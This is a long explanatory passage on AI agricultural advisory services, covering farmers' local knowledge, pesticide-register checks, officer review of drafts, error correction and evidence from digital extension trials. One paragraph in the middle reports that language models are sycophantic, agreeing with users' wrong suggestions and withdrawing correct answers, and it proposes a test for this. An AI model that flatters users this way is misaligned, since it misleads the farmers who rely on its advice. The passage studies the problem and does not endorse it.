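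Mixed cropping is a classic case in which farmers were right and officials were wrong. Colonial officials in West Africa, and many agronomists after them, advised growing one crop per field in neat rows. Farmers in northern Nigeria mostly kept growing cereals and legumes together. When economists surveyed villages there in the 1960s and 1970s, they found that mixed fields earned more per hectare than single-crop fields, and that their earnings were more dependable. Mixed fields also earned more per hour of work in June and July, when weeding takes all the labour a family has.

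The experts could miss this by measuring only one crop. Suppose a hectare of sorghum gives 1,000 kg and a hectare of groundnuts gives 800 kg. Grown together on one hectare, they give 650 kg of sorghum and 440 kg of groundnuts. A trial that measured only sorghum would record a 35% loss. But to get both harvests from separate fields, the farmer would need 0.65 hectares of sorghum and 0.55 of groundnuts, or 1.2 hectares in total. These figures are invented, but reviews of field experiments have found that separate fields need, on average, 1.2 to 1.3 times as much land for the same harvests.

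The same farmers sowed cotton late, although early cotton yields more, because they planted and weeded their food crops first. Advice to sow cotton early would have been correct about yields but could have left their families short of grain.

A farmer with machinery and plenty of fertiliser may do better with a single crop than with mixed cropping. But an advisor that assumes a field has only one crop can do damage, for example by recommending a weedkiller that is safe for sorghum and kills the groundnuts growing between the rows.

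### Why trial plots do better than farms

Official recommendations often start from trials on research stations, where the land is usually good and staff weed on time. The plots are also small, which can inflate the measured yield. Suppose researchers harvest a three-by-three-metre plot whose outer plants also draw light and nutrients from 25 centimetres of bare path on every side. The crop has used 12.25 square metres, but the researchers divide the harvest by nine, which overstates the yield by 36%.

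Kenya's official maize package of hybrid seed and two fertilisers raised yields sharply on experimental farms, but it was not profitable on average when Duflo, Kremer and Robinson tested it on farmers' own land. In that experiment, mentioned earlier, they compared the package with the farmer's usual methods on neighbouring plots of 30 square metres. A farmer who says that the official package doesn't pay may therefore be right about her farm.

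### What farmers can't see

The anthropologist Jeffery Bentley worked with farmers in Honduras and found that they knew most about plants, less about insects and least about plant diseases (*What farmers don't know can't help them*, 1989). He thinks this is partly because some things are easier to see than others. A farmer handles her maize every day, but she can't see a fungus spore or a virus.

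Some of the farmers believed that insects arise spontaneously, so they had no reason to watch for eggs. But the old man with the mango tree had watched ants closely enough to time their hatching, so an advisor can't assume that farmers everywhere know the same things.

Training can fill these gaps. *Science and people* (Bentley, Rodríguez and González, 1994) describes a course that taught Honduran farmers the insect biology they had been missing. Many of the farmers then used what they had learned to run their own experiments on controlling pests without synthetic pesticides.

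Farmers can also overlook things in plain sight. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied Indonesian seaweed farmers, who tie cut pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water. The 489 farmers they interviewed had done this for 18 years on average. Almost all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% couldn't say how big their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size.

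The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers, with about 300 pods each. For 65 farmers, they sorted the pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted a wider range of chosen weights and also compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres. Farmers paid attention to spacing, and most already used 15 centimetres, which was best for 80% of them. The typical farmer could have earned an estimated 7% more by planting the best of the three pod sizes already on the plot, and 38% more by choosing from the wider range. These estimates are projected from the trial harvests and assume that seaweed prices would stay the same.

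Hanna and colleagues' explanation is that paying attention takes effort. Suppose measuring pods takes effort worth $5, and a farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that size matters, in which case knowing the best size would earn her $100. The expected benefit is $2, so she doesn't measure. If size does matter, she won't learn this even from years of harvests, because she doesn't know which pod sizes produced them.

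An advisor may be able to judge quickly how far to trust a farmer's experience on a particular point by asking what she does now. If she says she plants her beans two hand-widths apart and explains why, her practice probably reflects years of adjustment. If she doesn't know how much chemical she mixes into each litre of spray, her spraying probably doesn't reflect that kind of experience.

### When experience goes out of date

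Traditional planting dates are based on past weather, so a changing climate makes them less reliable. Suppose the rains start three days later each decade. A farmer who relies on her own 30-year average will plant about four and a half days early, which is small compared with the usual variation between years. But a date her grandparents chose 60 years ago would be 18 days early, enough to lose the seedlings.

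Farmers in the same place can disagree by weeks about when the rains will start, as they did in Telangana, so they can't all be right. Official calendars and manuals also go out of date, and neighbours can't correct them as they can correct a farmer. If the advisor has a tested local forecast, it should usually give that more weight than the farmer's prediction or the official calendar, though the farmer still knows better which of her fields dries out first.

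### Who is likely to know what

| Subject | Who usually knows better | What the advisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| How the plot drains and where crops fail first | Farmer | Ask, and adjust the advice |
| Labour and cash available this month | Farmer | Fit the advice to them |
| Local buyers, and what the family likes to eat | Farmer | Offer options and let her choose |
| Hidden causes of disease | Advisor, where it has tested well | Explain the cause and how to check for it |
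| How poisonous a product is | Advisor, if it has the label | Hold its position |
| A pest that is new to the district | Advisor, if its sources are recent | Describe the signs and ask for a photo |
| Which products are approved | Advisor, if its sources are recent | Give the date of the information |
| This season's rain and harvest prices | Neither | Give odds or describe the worst case |
| How a new seed will do on this plot | Neither | Suggest a small trial |

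Whether the advisor should defer depends partly on its own reliability, because a model that invents doses is no better a source on chemicals than the farmer. Many questions also need both the advisor's technical knowledge and the farmer's local knowledge. For example, the advisor may correctly identify a fungus and suggest a treatment that takes three days of spraying, in a week when the farmer has to harvest her other field. She should be able to reject the treatment without disputing the diagnosis.

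### Deferring without just agreeing

A farmer's report should change the advice by as much as the evidence in it justifies. Suppose the farmer in the earlier fertiliser example says that fertiliser did nothing on her plot last year, although the rain was good. Suppose also that one plot in three is too degraded to respond, and that fertiliser visibly fails in a good year on 80% of degraded plots and 20% of healthy ones. Out of 300 plots, it would fail on 80 of the 100 degraded ones and 40 of the 200 healthy ones. Her report therefore raises the chance that her plot is degraded from one third to two thirds (80 of 120).

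In that example, the fertiliser gained $41 on average on a healthy plot and lost $9.50 on a degraded one, so her report cuts the expected gain from about $24 to about $7. A second failure in another good year would turn it into a loss of about $4, and the advisor should then tell her not to buy. It would be deferring to her because she supplied an observation that the manual couldn't have included.

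Suppose a farmer insists that a weedkiller is safe for sesame but has never used it on sesame. He would say the same thing if it were unsafe, so his confidence is not evidence and the advisor shouldn't change its advice. If he has sprayed it on sesame twice without harm, he may be right or may be thinking of a different product, so the advisor should ask which product and dose he used.

Language models often agree when they shouldn't, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by a team led by Anthropic researchers, found that a user's suggestion of a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%. Models also withdrew correct answers when the user only asked if they were sure. This happened partly because people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that match their own views. Those models are old, but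 in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

The farming tests described earlier don't measure sycophancy. A service could check for it by asking its advisor each question twice, adding a false belief the second time, such as "my neighbour always sprays this on sesame". It should also try adding a true local fact, such as "this field floods every July", and check that the advice changes.

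Farmers may also defer too much to the advisor. Most FarmerChat users in the Kenyan survey called its advice very trustworthy, and a farmer who trusts the advisor may not mention that she does things differently. So the advisor should ask what she and her neighbours usually do before it recommends anything.

### Why official advice dominates

AI advisors are likely to underweight local knowledge because their document collections contain little of it. Tests of these advisors can undervalue it too. Reza and colleagues scored even the answers to farmers' own questions against official publications, so a model would lose marks for recommending a sound local practice that wasn't in them.

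Even a collection meant to be local may contain only official documents. *AgriRegion* (2025) describes a system for giving region-specific advice that uses more than 70,000 documents for North Carolina, and calls the state extension service's publications the most critical part. Relying on such publications works where a well-funded service has written about local conditions for decades. But in the AIEP programme, Collis and colleagues found that up-to-date farming information was sometimes available only in English.

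An AI advisor may find little evidence on a topic that local farmers may know well, as Gupta's prototype at Wageningen shows. About 80% of its sources came from the university and 12% from CGIAR, an international network of research centres. When asked how to manage nutrients for finger millet in dry areas, it replied that the evidence was thin. That was much better than the answer from the same model without documents, which mentioned a nonexistent crop called "African catfish millet". But farmers in East Africa and India have grown finger millet for thousands of years. An advisor that finds no research on a crop should say so and add that experienced growers nearby may know.

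Disease is a similar case. Bentley and Thiele (1999), in *Bibliography*, a guide to research on farmers' knowledge of crop disease, note that few studies had examined what traditional farmers do and don't know about it. A developer would therefore have had little of this knowledge to include in an AI advisor.

Quality checks can remove local knowledge too. When Singh and colleagues generated extra training data for Digital Green's models, they scored each fact partly on whether it agreed with authoritative sources and dropped those that scored too low. This catches invented facts, but it would also drop a good village practice that nobody has published. The filter is reasonable because a mistaken folk remedy in the training data could reach thousands of farmers. It would be safer to include such practices by storing them separately and labeling them in the answer, for example as "some growers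 in your district report this, but nobody has tested it".

### Whose local knowledge?

Digital Green has done more than most to include farmers. Its reviewers include people who train lead farmers, and its sources include transcripts of extension videos. It also records farmers' speech, including, according to CGAP, in Bhojpuri, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. These recordings help its models recognise local farming terms, but they don't capture what the farmers know.

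The farmers who contribute may not be typical. Chambers described how visiting experts saw a distorted picture of village life because they stayed near the main roads, came in the dry season and talked mostly to men, better-off people and those already in a project. Flachs and Richards discuss "show farmers", who gain money or prestige by playing the part that a development programme's staff want to see. An AI advisor that learns from a video of such a farmer could present the programme's recommendations as local knowledge.

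An app has a similar bias because only people with a phone and the money to use it can contribute. Women who use FarmerChat in Kenya, India and Nigeria average slightly more messages than men (11.4 against 9.8), but these figures leave out women who share their husband's phone or have none. Where women grow the vegetables, a collection built on men's accounts will be weak on vegetables, which were already one of the weaker subjects in the Bihar test. Digital Green has experts try to provoke biased answers, and wants its advice to suit women who have less labour and fewer supplies.

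An advisor can leave out minority farmers even when it speaks their language. The Bengali test covers six dialects, but Reza and colleagues kept the chemicals, doses and numbers identical across them. That is right for a pesticide dose, though it also means that a question in Sylheti gets the standard answer in different words, without local knowledge from the hills or wetlands where Sylheti speakers farm.

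Asking more farmers isn't a complete answer. Bentley, in *Facts, Fantasies, and Failures of Farmer Participatory Research* (1994), complained that involving farmers in research had become popular before anyone had proved it worked. AI advisors add a new difficulty, since FarmerChat users often pass on its advice, and a developer who later collects "local practice" from their neighbours may be collecting the app's own answers.

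### Testing advice on one strip

When the farmer and the advisor disagree, or neither knows the answer, the farmer can often find it with a small trial. She picks two neighbouring strips with the same soil and slope, tosses a coin to decide which one gets the treatment, and does everything else the same on both. At harvest she ignores the outer rows and weighs the crop from the rest of each strip, using the same bucket.

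Both strips get the same rain, which removes the main reason farmers struggle to learn from ordinary harvests. In the fertiliser example, treating a tenth of the plot costs only $6, and she can lose at most $5 in a dry year.

One pair of strips can still mislead her, because neighbouring strips differ by chance. If the fertiliser did nothing, the treated strip would do better half the time, but with five neighbours each trying one pair, all five treated strips would do better only about 3% of the time. Plots vary, though, so a fertiliser that works on four farms may fail on the fifth.

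Farmers may need help to use the results of trials on their own plots. The Indonesian seaweed farmers saw or helped with the planting and weighing in their trials, but afterwards they changed almost nothing. Then the researchers gave each of them a simple table showing which pod size had earned the most on their plot. Two months later, the share who reported changing a method had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to farmers outside the trials, 11% of whom had made a change. Pods usually weigh about 100 grams, and theirs were about 7 grams heavier than the other farmers', though this difference could be due to chance.

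An AI advisor could easily remind the farmer at harvest time, ask for the two weights and tell her what the difference is worth. The seaweed farmers might also have found this comparison more persuasive than a recommendation. About 10% said they would change their methods on the advice of a government, a charity or a friend, but about 40% said they would because of results from other plots. No single recommended pod size would have suited them all. In the trials that sorted each farmer's own pods, the largest did best for about half the farmers and the smallest for about 30%.

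A strip trial is too slow for emergencies such as late blight and for tree crops, which may take years to respond. It works poorly for anything that spreads, since insects and spores move from the untreated strip to the treated one. It can't detect a 5% gain when neighbouring strips often differ by 20%. It covers only one season, so a drought-tolerant seed tried in a wet year may look like a waste of money.

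A farmer also should not use a trial strip to find out whether a pesticide is safe for people. The crop may look excellent even if the person who sprayed it falls ill or the harvest carries invisible residue. The advisor should stick to the label on safety, even if many neighbours say the product has never hurt them.

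## What should be checked before advice goes out, and what should follow a mistake?

An advisor can follow the label on pesticide safety only if software can read the label's information. Most governments keep that information in a register of permitted pesticides, which lists the crops, pests and doses each one is approved for. Comparing a draft answer with the register is the cheapest check a service can run before a farmer sees the advice.

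### Comparing a draft with the register

The software picks out each chemical in the draft, along with the crop, its growth stage and the dose. It looks up whether the product is legal, whether the approval covers that crop at that stage, and whether the dose is within the limit. If a draft fails, the software sends it back for rewriting or passes it to a person. This check could have stopped the advice that killed Wu's sesame, because it only has to look up whether fomesafen is approved for sesame.

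Pezego, the Ghanaian service in which extension officers verify drafts, runs a check of this kind. According to *Pezego-HITL*, the software turns a farmer's pest report into a search of a pesticide database, and a language model drafts advice from the results. An auditing step then looks for unregistered chemicals, unsafe doses and products banned in certain districts, and sends failed drafts back with instructions for rewriting them. The same small language model (GPT-5.4 nano) writes and audits the drafts, so the audit may miss the model's own errors. Ordinary code would be safer for numerical comparisons, such as whether a dose exceeds its limit.

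Reza and colleagues use ordinary code in KrishokTech to compare doses with official ranges, which typically takes about five milliseconds, but the system doesn't look up the legal status of every chemical. *AgroLLM* (Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues, 2026) takes its limits from 19 textbooks instead of a register. If a draft recommends more than 300 kg of nitrogen per hectare, for instance, the software sends the limit to the model with an instruction to revise. That limit would let through 200 kg for beans, which need very little, and a textbook can't show which products a country banned last year.

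Even a perfect check against the pesticide register catches only some mistakes. If a maize grower has caterpillars and the advisor recommends a fungicide, the advice can be useless although the product is legal and the dose is right.

### Reusing answers that an officer has approved

Farmers ask many of the same questions, so a service can store answers that an expert has approved and send them again. The difficulty is deciding when a new question is close enough to an old one. Pezego first requires the crop, the pest and the growth stage to match, and any difference sets the score to zero. Otherwise the score is

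s = 0.6g + 0.4t,

where g measures how well the locations match and t how similar the descriptions of the damage are. Both normally run from 0 to 1. Pezego reuses the stored answer if s is at least 0.83.

If the location matches perfectly (g = 1), the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. If g is 0.8, they need 0.875, and if g is below about 0.72, even identical descriptions are not enough. The emphasis on location makes sense because pests and available products vary from place to place. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95. Lower thresholds led to more reused answers but also more broken safety rules, and higher ones saved less time.

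The score leaves out the weather, although the model gets a forecast when it writes a new draft. An answer that an officer approved in a dry week could tell a farmer to spray a few hours before heavy rain. A wrong diagnosis is also dangerous, since the software would match the report to an approved answer about a different pest. A service should repeat the register check each time it reuses an answer, because a product's approval may have ended since the officer read it.

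Approved answers can also contradict each other. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, describe CataractBot, which answered questions from eye surgery patients at an Indian hospital. One doctor approved advice to wait 10 days before washing one's hair. Another changed it to two weeks, and both versions ended up in the bot's collection of approved answers. The bot then told some patients 10 days and others two weeks. Extension officers will also disagree about spraying intervals, so someone has to compare each new answer with those already in the collection.

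### What the Ghanaian tests measured

The Pezego researchers measured safety and usefulness separately. Their safety measure is the share of answers that obey every rule, so an answer that follows four rules out of five counts as a failure. Their usefulness measure gives partial credit, so an answer that should include a dose, a dilution and safety instructions scores two thirds if it leaves one out.

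They ran 1,240 simulated pest reports through Pezego and four simpler systems, all using GPT-5.4 nano.

| System | Answers that obeyed every rule | Average usefulness | Time within which 95% of answers were ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 78% | 8.4 seconds |
| With passages from documents | 71% | 84% | 12.1 seconds |
| With a database search | 83% | 88% | 14.8 seconds |
| With several models that check and rewrite drafts | 89% | 90% | 28.6 seconds |
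| Pezego, with stored answers | 94% | 95% | 12.9 seconds |

Replacing document passages with a database search improved safety by 12 percentage points, the most of any single change. Pezego used stored answers for 739 of the 1,240 reports (60%), which is why it was faster than the system above it. It still broke at least one rule in about 74 reports.

A simulation can't show how well Pezego would work for real farmers, who send blurred photos and leave out the growth stage. The 60% reuse rate depends on how varied the researchers made the reports. The test didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice or whether the pests died, and the times exclude any wait for an officer.

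A larger model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did the scoring. The researchers checked its judgements against officers' decisions on 135 reports from training sessions. The model flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had substantially changed, and two that they had accepted. These counts give 96% agreement, although the paper gives 91.9%. Nineteen corrected drafts are too few to show how reliably the model spots a bad answer.

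The officers accepted the other 116 drafts, or 86%. Most of their 19 corrections involved pesticides, such as adding a local brand name or the exact amount for a knapsack sprayer. In a survey, 14 of the 30 officers agreed that they had seen the AI make a mistake or give incorrect advice. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed thought the app had saved crops, but they had no untreated field for comparison. Also, 22 of them farmed more than five acres, which is large for a smallholder.

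### What does officer review cost?

If an officer needs three minutes to check a draft, reviewing 100,000 answers would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half people working full time for a year. A service of this size could afford that, but the officers in the Ghanaian survey already support an average of about 1,480 farmers each. Expert capacity is limited even where governments have organised it well. India's Kisan Sarathi, with 4,767 scientists, has handled 1.92 million questions, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). FarmerChat has given more than four times as many answers.

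Three minutes may also be optimistic. Hospitals have more experience with AI drafts, with mixed results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Many felt that drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent. A study described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) found that doctors may need longer to fix a draft than to write a reply themselves. Agronomists may do better with short answers about common pests. In Ghana, officers kept most of the text in the drafts they substantially corrected, changing 38% of the words on average.

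In a pest outbreak, the delay from checking drafts is a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose an officer can check 60 drafts a day and normally receives 40. Fall armyworm arrives, and 150 come in each day. After five days, 450 drafts are waiting, which is more than a week's work, and the caterpillars have burrowed into the maize, where sprays hardly reach them. But most of those 150 farmers probably have the same problem. If the officer writes one careful answer for armyworm on young maize and the service reuses it, the number of drafts that need individual checks may fall to 30 a day.

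Another way to avoid the wait is to send the answer first and check it later. CataractBot replied in about nine seconds, marked the answer as unverified, and asked a doctor or patient coordinator to confirm or correct it. The check took 160 minutes on average, even with reminders and a backup doctor. That delay doesn't matter for a question about next week's diet, but a farmer with a full sprayer may have finished the field by then. A farm service could send the harmless steps at once, such as how to confirm the pest, and hold back the chemical and dose until an officer has checked them.

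### Officers who approve without reading

Review only helps if the reviewer notices mistakes. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to patients. Of these drafts, 58% needed no editing, and 7% would have been unsafe if sent unchanged. In the same study, replies that doctors had edited were closer in length and content to the AI's drafts than to replies doctors wrote by hand, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The doctors may have liked the extra explanation in the drafts, but the researchers warned that heavy reliance on drafts could let errors through.

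The same doubt applies to the 86% of drafts that Ghana's officers accepted, since careful and careless officers both press "verify". Suppose 60 of every 1,000 drafts break a safety rule, as in the simulation. An officer who catches 80% of them lets 12 through, while one who catches 30% lets 42 through. Farmers in the survey said that an officer's approval makes them trust advice more, so careless review could do more harm than no review.

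A service can measure how carefully officers check drafts by planting errors, as KrishokTech's developers did to test their software. It could slip a few drafts with wrong doses into each officer's queue, making sure none can reach a farmer, and record the share each officer catches. Having officers type in the dose from the register might also help, since they would have to look it up.

### Which answers should people review first?

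Most services will have to review a sample of answers after they go out. According to *Generative AI for Farming* (Loukides, 2024), Digital Green's staff read 15% of FarmerChat's usage logs in 2024, when it had some 15,000 users. FarmerChat has now given more than 8 million answers, and reading 15% of them at three minutes each would take 30 people about a year.

Reviewing a random sample of answers works well for catching errors that repeat. If reviewers read 1% of answers, a wrong stored answer will reach an average of 100 farmers before a reviewer sees it. If they read 15%, it will reach about seven. But if the model makes a mistake only once, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. A random sample also measures the error rate. For example, 40 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 would suggest a true rate between about 3% and 5%.

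Reviewers can do more good by also choosing some answers deliberately. Singh and colleagues group similar FarmerChat questions and give priority to those that are frequent, unusual, previously flagged or answered with low confidence. About 20% of question types account for 70% of the questions, so a small number of checks can cover many questions. Two people independently score a fifth of the answers. Another tenth of the queue repeats answers that reviewers have already scored, to show whether their standards have drifted. The system is thorough, but by early 2026 its reviewers had covered only about 25,000 answers, mostly to improve future ones.

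These four criteria leave out how much harm a mistake would do. Li and colleagues supply a list of high-risk subjects that includes pesticide doses, disease, food safety, extreme weather and spending on supplies. A simple way to combine the two approaches is to multiply the number of farmers who will get an answer by the chance that it is wrong and the loss if it is. With invented figures:

| Answer | Farmers | Chance it is wrong | Loss per farmer | Expected loss |
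|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored armyworm dose | 2,000 | 2% | $50 | $2,000 |
| Common tip about weeding | 5,000 | 5% | $1 | $250 |
| New spray advice for one vegetable grower | 1 | 30% | $400 | $120 |

The stored dose should be checked first, although it is the answer least likely to be wrong. An expert should check every such answer before it is stored, ideally with a second expert for pesticides. The vegetable grower's answer should also get a three-minute check, but only if it can be done before she sprays.

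### Why AI mistakes need their own repair

Even at 4%, the lowest rate of invented details in the Bangladeshi test, an advisor that answers 100,000 treatment questions will give 4,000 bad answers. If all of them were wrong doses and a checker caught the same share as KrishokTech's did (114 out of 118), about 140 would still reach farmers.

An extension officer who misremembers a dose can mislead the farmers he visits, but the officer in the next district probably remembers it correctly. A wrong answer stored in an AI advisor goes to everyone whose question matches it. If it matches 2% of 100,000 questions, 2,000 farmers get the same bad advice, many of them neighbours. When one family's crop fails, relatives nearby can often lend grain, but they can't if their crops failed too because they followed the same advice.

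Repeated mistakes are also the easiest to repair, because finding one makes it possible to find the others. An officer can't list everyone he has told the wrong dose over the years, but a service with good logs could do so in minutes.

### What a service needs to keep

To repair a mistake, the service needs a record of the question as the farmer asked it, the transcription and translation, the passages and model it used, the answer it sent, who approved it and how to reach the farmer. KrishokTech keeps part of this by recording the steps behind each answer, typically nine. Reza and colleagues inspected 100 of these records and found the steps in the right order in all of them. Such logs contain personal information, so a service should tell farmers what it keeps and for how long. But if it deletes phone numbers after a week, it can't warn farmers about mistakes it finds later.

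The record also helps the service find the cause of a mistake. If an outdated leaflet led to one wrong dose, the service can search for every other answer that used the leaflet. Singh and colleagues link each machine-generated fact in their training data to its source so they can recheck it when the source changes. Removing an error is easy in a system that uses retrieval. When Reza and colleagues took ten passages out of their collection and put them back, each rebuild took about a fifth of a second. Removal is harder if the model learned the error in training, because there is no passage to delete. The service then has to block the dose with a rule until it can retrain the model.

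After fixing any mistake, the service should check that the change hasn't made other answers worse. Digital Green does this by repeatedly asking FarmerChat a set of questions that have approved answers.

### Asking farmers what happened

Reviewers can find mistakes that contradict a manual, but only farmers can report that a correct-looking answer killed the crop. The right time to ask farmers depends on how quickly the damage would show.

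| Advice | When to ask | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller | The next day and a week later | Has any of the crop wilted or turned brown? |
| Insecticide | After a few days | Do you still see live caterpillars? |
| Planting date | Three weeks after planting | Did the seedlings come up, and are they alive? |
| Fertiliser | At harvest | How many bags did you get, and how was the rain? |

A single report of crop damage proves little, because crops fail for many reasons, but a cluster is more informative. If one farmer in 50 normally reports damage after using a weedkiller, and eight out of 50 who got the same stored answer do, staff should withdraw that answer the same day. Farmers who lost a crop may have stopped using the service, so staff should also phone some of those who don't reply. The 60 Decibels phone survey in Kenya shows that this is possible, though it was done only once.

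Farmers also need a way to report problems without waiting for a message. Pezego has a button that calls the officer who checked the report, and the 36 farmers rated it 4.56 out of 5 for urgent problems.

### Telling everyone who got the wrong answer

A correction has to reach farmers who have already acted as well as those who haven't. For the insecticide error described earlier, a notice might read:

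> On 3 June we told you to mix 5 ml of imidacloprid in each litre of water. That was wrong. The right amount is 0.5 ml in each litre. If you have already sprayed, do not pick or eat the crop, and call this number. Please tell anyone you shared our advice with.

The last sentence matters because 79% of the FarmerChat users surveyed in Kenya had recently passed on its advice. Farmers who use the service by voice should get a call instead of a text. A service should send notices only for mistakes that could cost money or harm someone, because a farmer who gets one every week will stop reading them.

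A public error report would give the number of answers reviewed, the error rate for each subject, the serious mistakes, how long each took to find and how many farmers the service warned. Other services could then check whether they use the leaflet or model behind a mistake. The number reviewed is essential because a service that never looks for mistakes can truthfully report none. For the same reason, few services will publish these reports voluntarily, so the governments and foundations that fund the services should require them.

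### Which services do any of this?

| Service | Checks | What follows a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pezego, Ghana | Pesticide database, stored answers, review by officers | Officers' corrections update the stored answers |
| KrishokTech, Bangladesh | Software checks doses and refers some requests to a helpline | Staff can replace a faulty passage |
| FarmerChat, several countries | Experts review selected answers, mostly afterwards | Corrections go into later versions of the models |
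| CataractBot, an Indian hospital | Doctors and coordinators check answers after patients get them | The patient gets the corrected answer |

The farming services mostly use corrections to improve later answers. There seems to be no published account of a service that warns farmers about wrong advice it has already given or regularly publishes its mistakes, though some may do so without describing it.

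CataractBot comes closest, but its repair system sometimes failed. Over 24 weeks, doctors and coordinators marked 319 answers as wrong or incomplete, and they never corrected 18 of them despite reminders. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that the staff were overworked and that writing a correction takes effort. Staff were also more likely to neglect questions about a single patient's case, because those answers couldn't be stored and reused to save them work later. Staff at a farming service would be similarly tempted to neglect a grower whose unusual crop nobody else asks about.

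## Is fallible AI advice better than what farmers have now?

Even a service that checks its drafts and corrects its mistakes will sometimes give advice that loses a farmer her crop. Whether she should use it anyway depends on where else she would get advice. In a large study in the Indian state of Odisha, only 25% of farmers had sought information from government extension officers (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, 2025). Most relied on other farmers and on dealers, the shopkeepers who sell seed and chemicals. When 60 Decibels interviewed FarmerChat users in Kenya, 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative.

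The case for accepting imperfect advice is strongest for these farmers. A farmer with caterpillars in her maize has to decide this week how to deal with them. If an AI advisor would be right eight times out of ten and the shopkeeper five, she is better off with the AI advisor, even though it will sometimes mislead her. If the developer waits until the advisor never makes mistakes, she has to rely on the shopkeeper in the meantime.

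### How good is a dealer's advice?

Struelens, Rivera and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of dealers, reported in *Pesticide misuse among small Andean farmers stems from pervasive misinformation by retailers*. Local farmers and agronomy students posed as customers and visited 1,489 pesticide sellers in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Each showed the seller a photo of a common local pest and asked what it was, what to buy and how to use it. The researchers wrote down the answers straight afterwards and compared them with the manufacturers' datasheets.

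Only 11.8% of the recommendations were correct in every respect, from diagnosis to dose. About 23% of the sellers misidentified the pest, and 14% suggested the wrong kind of product, such as a fungicide for an insect. About half chose a product that was wrong for the pest or the crop. A third of the doses were too high, by up to eight times, and 19% were too low.

The scoring was strict. A product counted as wrong if no datasheet listed it for that crop and pest. Many minor Andean crops appear on no datasheet, so any product a seller recommended for those crops counted as wrong. Potatoes accounted for 93% of the correct recommendations. A seller who suggested several products had to be right about all of them. But the overdoses are still a serious problem, because the researchers judged doses only for products that suited the crop and pest.

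Dealers elsewhere often give no advice. In central and western Uganda in 2019, farmers posing as customers with fall armyworm in their maize got advice in 27% of 94 purchases. About half of the products they bought were officially recommended.

AI advisors would probably do better than the Andean dealers, although the available tests are hard to compare. In the photo test described earlier, a current model identified 62% of crop diseases when it had similar cases to consult. In the Bangladeshi test, the best model gave the full official treatment for 54% of questions when it had the correct passage. If both rates held for the same farmer, about 33% of answers would be right from diagnosis to dose, nearly three times the dealers' rate. But the models chose from a list of diseases, and the testers gave them the right passage. The dealers identified 77% of the pests, a higher rate than the models',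 perhaps because those pests were common locally. A fair test would show the same photos to dealers, extension officers and an AI advisor.

There is much less evidence on how accurate officers are. They have nothing to sell and can look at the field, which should help. But they often work from the same regional recommendations as AI advisors, which aren't profitable on every farm. An officer who knows the district may well give better advice than any current AI advisor, but that doesn't help a farmer who never meets an officer.

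A farmer who uses an AI advisor still has to buy the product from a dealer. If she brings a product name and a dose, she can notice when the dealer suggests something else. But if the product is out of stock, the dealer may sell her a substitute, and then she depends on his advice again. In Chuzhou, the shop sold Wu all four chemicals on his list, so neither the chatbot nor the dealer prevented the mistake.

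### What digital advice has achieved in trials

Better advice helps only if farmers act on it. The evidence so far comes mostly from older services, in which people wrote or recorded the messages. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, combined six randomised trials of text messages in Kenya and Rwanda, covering 128,000 maize farmers. The messages recommended lime for acidic soil and, in four of the trials, types of fertiliser that few farmers used. The researchers measured purchases from sales records and discount coupons rather than relying on farmers' own reports.

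The messages raised the odds that a farmer followed the recommendation by 22%. If 10 farmers in 100 would have bought lime anyway, about 12 would buy it after the messages. That is a small effect, but texts are cheap. Some Kenyan services charged up to $0.003 per text in 2020. At that price, sending ten texts to 100 farmers costs $3, or $1.50 for each extra buyer. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that a large programme would return about $46 for every dollar spent. They didn't measure harvests, so this estimate depends on field trials of how much lime and fertiliser add to maize yields.

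The effect faded after one season unless the messages continued. Repeating a message helped, but adding a phone call from a field officer didn't. Messages that mentioned local soil tests worked no better than basic ones.

Other programmes have had mixed results. Text messages to Kenyan sugarcane growers, which raised yields in the trial mentioned earlier, had no clear effect in a second trial. The Devex opinion article *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* counts more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and says that early text services in India and video advice in Burkina Faso had limited effects.

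The Odisha trial is the best evidence on harvests. It tested Ama Krushi, a free phone service that PxD built with the state government. The service sends farmers recorded advice every week and lets them record questions, which agronomists answer within a few days. Cole and colleagues, two of whom work for PxD, recruited 13,675 rice farmers in 2021 and offered the service to a randomly chosen half. They then surveyed the first 5,204 farmers to join.

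Over two seasons, the farmers with the service harvested 4.1% more rice, and their yield per hectare was 1.7% higher. In the second season, 21% of farmers without the service reported losing more than half their rice. The service cut that rate by about a tenth, or roughly two farmers in every 100. Most of the benefit came in places with bad weather. The service cut severe losses by 21% where rain was scarce, but it made no difference where a river flooded suddenly, since no advice could have saved those fields.

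The figures for harvests and losses came from farmers' own reports. Satellite estimates of yield also showed a gain in the first season, but none in the second, possibly because farmers had changed which part of the plot they planted.

The service cost $0.76 per farmer in 2021 and $0.37 by the time the state took it over in 2022. Cole and colleagues estimate a long-run benefit of about ten dollars for each dollar spent. That estimate is less certain than the harvest figures because it uses one season's profits in areas hit by heavy rain. Across all the farmers, the effect on profit could have been between a loss of about $20 and a gain of about $29.

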